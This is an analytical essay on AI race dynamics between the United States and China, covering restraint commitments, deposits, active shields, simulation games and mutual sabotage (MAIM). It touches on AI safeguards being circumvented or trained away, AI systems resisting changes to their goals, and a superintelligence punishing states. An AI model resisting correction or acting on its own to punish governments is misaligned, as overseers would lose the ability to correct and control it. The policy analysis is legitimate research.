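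Fearon's argument has another gap, which matters especially for China. He is mainly concerned with invasion and military coercion, but the Chinese Communist Party has long feared losing power through subversion at home. He expects AI to make propaganda and subversion more effective, and lists this among AI's main dangers, but he thinks it would increase division and distrust rather than give an outsider control over another country's politics. A one-party government might fear division and distrust almost as much as outside control, and nuclear weapons are of little use against either.

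### Mueller on belief

Mueller argues in the same volume that governments' reactions to AGI will depend on what they believe it can do and how soon they expect it, so whether leaders accept Fearon's argument matters more than whether it is true. A Chinese leader who wrongly thought the United States was about to neutralise China's nuclear weapons would be as desperate as one who was right. Mueller compares such a leader to Japan's government in 1941.

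But false beliefs can also make a rival less eager to race. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to copy the results by espionage and put them to better use. They might also doubt that the American government could control a system built by a private company. A leader with these beliefs has no reason to take risks with safety to be first, whatever Washington declares. Mazarr's report and the Chinese state's emphasis on applying AI across the economy are more consistent with this account than with a comparison to Japan in 1941, though Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly after a dramatic American success.

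Mueller also doubts that statements carry much weight compared with behaviour, and he expects rivals to go by a government's actions when its words conflict with them. Foreign audiences can nearly always find some words or actions that confirm what they already suspect. This gives reason to doubt that the National Defense Strategy carried much weight in Beijing, where readers also had the AI Action Plan, the chip controls and the Pentagon's AI strategy to consider. It also gives reason to doubt that hostile statements do harm, since a Chinese official who already suspects the worst will learn little from another speech about dominance.

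Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that if such suspicion became so extreme that falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control". In the models, such an attitude corresponds to an enmity close to 1. The warning is a forecast, and no government has yet said that it would accept such a risk.

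### What happened in the Intelligence Rising games

No government has yet faced the choice, so some researchers have simulated it. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies as they compete to develop what its designers call radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total.

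The players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Spying was widespread. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and players often broke them in secret. Teams tended to reach the most advanced AI at about the same time, so there was often no single winner.

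The finding most relevant to war aims is that the organisers came to believe an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to success. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if such an agreement protected Western states. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, the organisers explain that without such a treaty, a state that is behind will probably feel justified in attacking, because it may see its rival's deployment as a threat to its existence.

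The games are weak evidence. The results are what three facilitators recalled in structured interviews with an outsider, not counts of what happened in each game. The facilitators had also helped design the game, which was meant partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its rules already reflected their view of the danger. Someone playing China's president has no regime to lose, and may attack because it makes a good ending to the game. The organisers also didn't vary what the leading side declared and compare the results, as a test of the claim would require.

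Taken at face value, the games support the first three links in the chain better than the fourth. Players who expected to lose their independence did take greater risks, but the risk Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe most clearly is war. The neglect of safety they saw resulted mainly from competition between companies, which had profits and market position at stake rather than a government's survival.

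## Proposals for making limited aims believable

The organisers of the Intelligence Rising games came to think that rivals would need a guarantee of each other's independence. A guarantee helps only if the weaker side believes it, and in February 2026 Patell and Guest set out how the United States might make one credible. Under the policy they call *restraint*, the United States would decide not to threaten another country's survival even if American AI made this easy. It could still win the race and keep its lead, whereas other proposals would have it stay level with its rivals or not build superintelligence at all.

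The promise is subject to the commitment problem of a rising state, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift* problem. If the United States broke a promise today, it could lose allies and trade. If it had a decisive strategic advantage, it might need neither, and if AI had made its economy many times larger, a penalty that would be ruinous now might be trivial. Its good behaviour while other countries can punish it is also weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not.

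The leaders or their intentions may also change, which is the *type shift* problem. In game theory, a player's type is something about it that the others cannot observe, here how much it wants to dominate them. No official has held the power that AI might give them, so a rival has no record to judge by and may assume the worst.

### Four ways to pay for trust

Because words alone are easy to offer, Patell and Guest look for promises backed by costly signals. They use a list of four such signals from the political scientist Kai Quek.

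| Signal | When the state pays | Does breaking the promise cost extra? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Yes | A public vow that voters would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No | Building a military base abroad |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No | Maintaining that base |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Yes | A deposit held by a third party |

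A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty depends for its credibility on audience costs, the penalties a leader faces for breaking a public promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish a state that breaks its word by treating it worse in future, which matters little if that state no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think breaking the vow would still have a downside, because the United States would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have outgrown its rivals in peace, but they doubt this would be enough to make the vow believable.

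A proof in the paper's appendix shows why sunk costs fail. In the model, the leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to dominate the rival.

Suppose that an attack would do 10 units of harm to each side, and that domination would be worth 50 units to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader will spend up to 10 to avoid the attack. An aggressive leader will spend up to 60, because avoiding the attack also lets it dominate its rival. It will match anything a restrained leader is willing to spend, so the rival learns nothing from the spending. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Spending is more informative when a state makes a threat, because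 a state that cares more about a dispute will spend more to prove it.

### How large a deposit would have to be

A deposit avoids this problem because the leader loses it only by breaking the promise. Suppose domination is worth 50 to an aggressive leader, and the leader deposits 30 with a third party, which returns the money if the leader leaves the rival alone. An aggressive leader would still gain 20 by breaking its promise, so the deposit must be at least 50 to remove the incentive. A restrained leader would get its deposit back. Both kinds of leader would pay, so the rival still could not tell them apart, but it would no longer need to because neither would gain by breaking the promise.

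The deposit has to be larger if the leader might take it back by force. An aggressive leader with an even chance of recovering it expects to lose only half, so the deposit has to be 100. If AI turned out to make domination worth 500, a deposit of 50 would be almost useless.

The required deposit is smaller if the rival is unsure whether the leader wants to dominate it. Suppose the rival would lose 40 if dominated and 10 if it attacked. It then attacks only if it sees more than a 25% chance of domination. It may also think that aggressive leaders differ in how much they want to dominate, in which case a small deposit will restrain some of them.

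| What the rival believes | Deposit needed to prevent an attack |
|---|---|
| The leader will gain a decisive advantage and values domination at 50 | 50 |
| The leader will gain the advantage, but there is only a 60% chance that it is aggressive, and aggressive leaders value domination at anything from 0 to 50 | 30 |
| The same, but there is only an even chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage | 9 |

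Patell and Guest expect real rivals to have such doubts. A rival might also expect the American lead to be temporary, in which case the promise would only have to last until the rival caught up.

Changes of leadership make the calculation harder. In the appendix, a rival that fully trusts the present leader still attacks if it thinks the leader is too likely to turn aggressive before gaining the advantage. With these numbers, the limit on that probability is again 25%. Unlike a promise that depends on the leader's good character, a deposit of 50 would also restrain an aggressive successor, unless that successor valued domination more highly.

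### Rules for AI systems and limits on presidents

Some proposed measures need no major technical breakthrough. AI developers write *model specifications*, which set out how a system should behave, and train their systems to follow them. The United States could have developers add a rule about respecting other countries' sovereignty, something it has already promised to do in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. A system that refused to help overthrow a foreign government would make domination harder under any president.

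Training does not reliably produce such refusals. Users have often got AI systems to do things developers had tried to prevent, and anyone with a full copy of a system can cheaply undo the training. A rival would have to believe that every American system it knew about obeyed the rule and that there were no secret ones. To check for secret systems, it might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. Even an obedient system could contribute to ordinary research that later led to weapons, or help build a successor without the rule.

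Developers could try to make each system refuse to work on any successor that lacked the rule. Patell and Guest warn that this would be risky, because developers may need to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents. The measure could therefore weaken one of the main protections against losing control. Special chips that block dangerous capabilities are another possibility, but they may take several years to develop.

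Congress could make it harder for a president to order a first strike, meaning an attack meant to prevent retaliation. The Constitution requires its approval for a formal war, but presidents have often used force without it. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report to Congress within 48 hours of using force and stop within 60 days unless it agrees. Government lawyers argued that the 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities", and that the 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. A law requiring the president to consult Congress first would at least give members a chance to object and make ignoring them politically riskier.

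Such a law would be hard to write. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Congress did not pass that bill or two later ones. A president could also choose covert action, which the White House can sometimes legally disclose to only eight members of Congress. And a Congress hostile to China might approve the attack.

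Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, opening secret weapons programmes to more oversight, and holding regular talks so that a rival has fresh evidence of American intentions. They acknowledge that new rules for AI weapons could backfire by making such weapons seem close.

All these measures bind the government, but companies build the most advanced American systems. Patell and Guest reply that the government buys AI from these companies and may work more closely with them in future. Rivals may also see little difference between the companies and the government. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

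### Chips held abroad and weapons that only defend

Money would be an awkward deposit because the United States would eventually want it back, and could break its promise once repaid. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. To avoid losing the chips, the United States would have to secure them at the same moment as it overpowered its rival, which is harder than overpowering the rival alone.

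The host would need the courage to destroy chips belonging to the most powerful state in the world, and it would have to resist pressure from the rival to destroy them on a pretext. The chips would also have to be worth about as much to the United States as domination, and few presidents would leave assets that valuable abroad. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up this much sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should.

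*Active shields* are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in 1987. American nuclear weapons already have locks that stop individuals from using them without authorisation, but an active shield would have to restrain a whole government. The rival would need to be sure that the locks were genuine and that the United States had no secret replacements that lacked them. It would also need to know that the rest of the American arsenal was too small for conquest.

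A shield also has to recognise an attack. The United States might trick its own shields into detecting a false attack so that it could strike first, or the rival might trick them into missing a real one. A simpler restriction, such as making missiles shut down when they enter a rival's airspace, would be more reliable because it depends only on the missile's location.

Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would lock or destroy important American assets, such as military data centres, if it detected an American first strike. This would punish the United States even if no other country was strong enough to do so. But like the Soviet Perimeter system, it might respond to a false signal, and it would then cripple the country that built it.

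Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that a future superintelligence could punish a dominant state that had broken an AI agreement to build it. Governments would agree publicly that anyone who gained by breaking the agreement should suffer a penalty greater than the gain, and this would also serve as guidance to the superintelligence on how it ought to treat that state. The proposal would solve the power shift problem only if the superintelligence cared about the agreement, and it would not deter a government that expected to control its system.

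### Whether a reassured rival would be more careful

Patell and Guest want to prevent an attack on the United States, and they mention reckless AI development by rivals only in a footnote. A frightened rival might attack or cut safety corners, but it is easier to dissuade it from attacking. Attacking a nuclear power is so dangerous that a little reassurance may be enough to rule it out. Cutting corners is a matter of degree, so the same reassurance may reduce it only slightly.

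In the deposit example, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 25%. Suppose it is sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, and a promise lowers its estimate of the chance that the leader has maximalist aims from 30% to 24%. The rival then calls off the attack. The same promise has less effect in the earlier illustration, where cutting corners raises a laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 50%. The largest risk of disaster the laggard will tolerate falls only from about 15% to 14%. Complete trust would lower it to 7% rather than zero, because the laggard would still prefer to win.

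A temporary promise might even make the rival hurry. Patell and Guest suggest that if the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, the rival could use the time until then to improve its own AI and restore some balance of power. That makes an attack less tempting. But a government that expects its protection to run out has a strong reason to skip tests to catch up in time.

The United States would also find it hard to make its promise conditional on a rival's safety practices, because a rival can hide a skipped safety test more easily than a bombing. Restraint would not relieve commercial pressure, since a Chinese company that was certain of China's independence would still want to beat its competitors.

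Inspections would probably help the most. Inspectors who could confirm that a system followed a rule about sovereignty might also be able to confirm that its developer had tested it properly. But the methods are still at an early stage, and governments would have to let foreigners look closely at their most valuable technology.

Beliefs about the technology may matter as much as beliefs about the rival. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the United States should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A Chinese promise of restraint might have calmed them, but so might a good argument that being first mattered less than they thought.

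### Pledges, resilience and rewards

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes a more modest promise: the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI development. He accepts that they trust each other too little for pledges to be enough, so he also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, watch Chinese progress closely, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. His main recommendation is resilience, which includes dispersing and protecting AI facilities and preparing society for cyberattacks and other disasters caused by AI.

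The plan depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no country faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, the power shift problem becomes much easier. Each side could see how the other used a small advantage before it gained a larger one, and Powell's theory predicts war only when power shifts quickly. Mazarr admits that a single decisive threshold could change everything. His advice to keep up with China may also leave both countries in a close race, with little time for safety.

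Frelinger and Mueller give resilience an even larger role. Their Rideout strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons and make its own AI industry harder to disrupt.

The effect on safety depends on which side becomes resilient. If the leader protects its data centres, a frightened laggard can no longer rely on sabotage and may put more effort into racing. If the laggard protects itself, coming second becomes less dangerous, so it has less reason to gamble. Fearon's advice on protecting nuclear forces would have this effect in China. RAND also argues that a durable strategy depends less on how a country develops AI models than on how it deploys them and prepares its society. A government that believed this would feel less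 pressure to finish first.

Another approach is to change American aims themselves. *AI and Grand Strategy*, a 2026 essay from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes restraint as avoiding foreign military commitments and concentrating on the economy. The essay argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten American survival, because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, and predicts that several centres of AI power will coexist. The United States could then rely less on punitive trade measures. China would notice such a change and would probably find it more convincing than a speech.

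The CSIS essay has no plan for binding later governments, however, and its message is mixed. It still supports the United States leading the world in AI, and it praises parts of the AI Action Plan, which calls for unchallenged American dominance. It also favours lighter regulation of American technology companies, which could make American AI less safe even if China felt less threatened.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller treats "reassure and reward" as one of three ways to prevent an attack, along with better defences and threats of retaliation. The United States could let American and Chinese firms develop AI together, make its own work more transparent, or even leave its data centres open to attack as a kind of hostage. Mueller thinks such measures may for now work better with other countries than with China, but he cautions against assuming that the present hostility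 will last.

The three approaches can conflict. The United States cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed, and any technology it shares would make China stronger. Mueller adds that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. They are therefore better suited than a single promise to discouraging corner-cutting. For example, access to American technology could depend on passing safety tests, if both sides agreed on how to check the results.

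### Sabotage as an alternative to trust

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner lasting dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that no state could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence. They write that an American promise to use the technology only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

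Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that even allies would worry about the leader losing control of its system. Restraint does not remove this worry, because a government can keep every promise and still cause a disaster.

Under MAIM, a state would start with limited sabotage and escalate if its rival carried on. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects easy targets, because their data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and most laboratories have poor security. The clearest reason for sabotage would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. MAIM therefore deals with unsafe development more directly than restraint does, by threatening to punish a particular dangerous method, much as Baker threatened to punish Iraq for using chemical weapons.

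Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that the threat would work. As Mazarr later summarised their case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A threatened state might not stop anyway, because giving up its programme would be about as bad for it as having the programme destroyed. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

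Mazarr adds that a state could escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before its rival struck. This is the most worrying objection for safety, because the chance of escape gives the threatened state a reason to work faster and in secret.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two ways monitoring could fail. A state might miss a rival's breakthrough, or it might mistake ordinary work for one and attack needlessly. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to dominance, and that spies would detect this 80% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of other years. An alarm would be correct only about 30% of the time.

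Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is another critique. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could quickly turn a small lead into an enormous one.

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reply to the RAND critics that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think recursive AI self-improvement would probably take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, and no country has shut down the US power grid. A state that refused to stop would still have to divert money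 from research to protecting its project.

Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss trust without considering whether states could build it deliberately. The deposit example suggests that whether they could depends on what the rival already believes. If the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, almost no promise the leader could realistically make will be enough, and Hendrycks and Khoja are nearly right to dismiss trust. If the rival seriously doubts either, a much smaller commitment may prevent an attack. Patell and Guest agree with Hendrycks and Khoja that inspections are valuable, but the latter expect states to accept them only under the threat of sabotage.

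### What the United States would give up

Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of restraint is to benefit the United States, because a war with China would be extremely harmful even if the United States won. This is their answer to Americans who would see restraint as a gift to an adversary. The policy makes sense if a lower risk of such a war is worth more than the ability to destroy other governments. They point out that the United States made similar choices in the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

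A rival might still take advantage by exaggerating its fear if doing so brings concessions. Patell and Guest recognise that once the United States can bind itself, its adversaries may press it to make promises that it should refuse. They leave the problem to future research, but recommend developing commitments that suit only reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. A missile that cannot enter another country's airspace fits that description well, but chips held abroad do not, because a rival could try to make their return depend on anything it wanted.

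Their plan also binds only the United States, and they leave open how other countries could make similar commitments. If the United States gave up its offensive weapons and China then overtook it, American restraint would have protected China but not the United States.

The United States would keep most of its other leverage, including export controls and its technological lead, and it could still use active shields to respond to an attack. But if active shields made up most of its arsenal, it could no longer credibly threaten a rival's government for deploying a dangerous AI system, or for anything else short of an attack.
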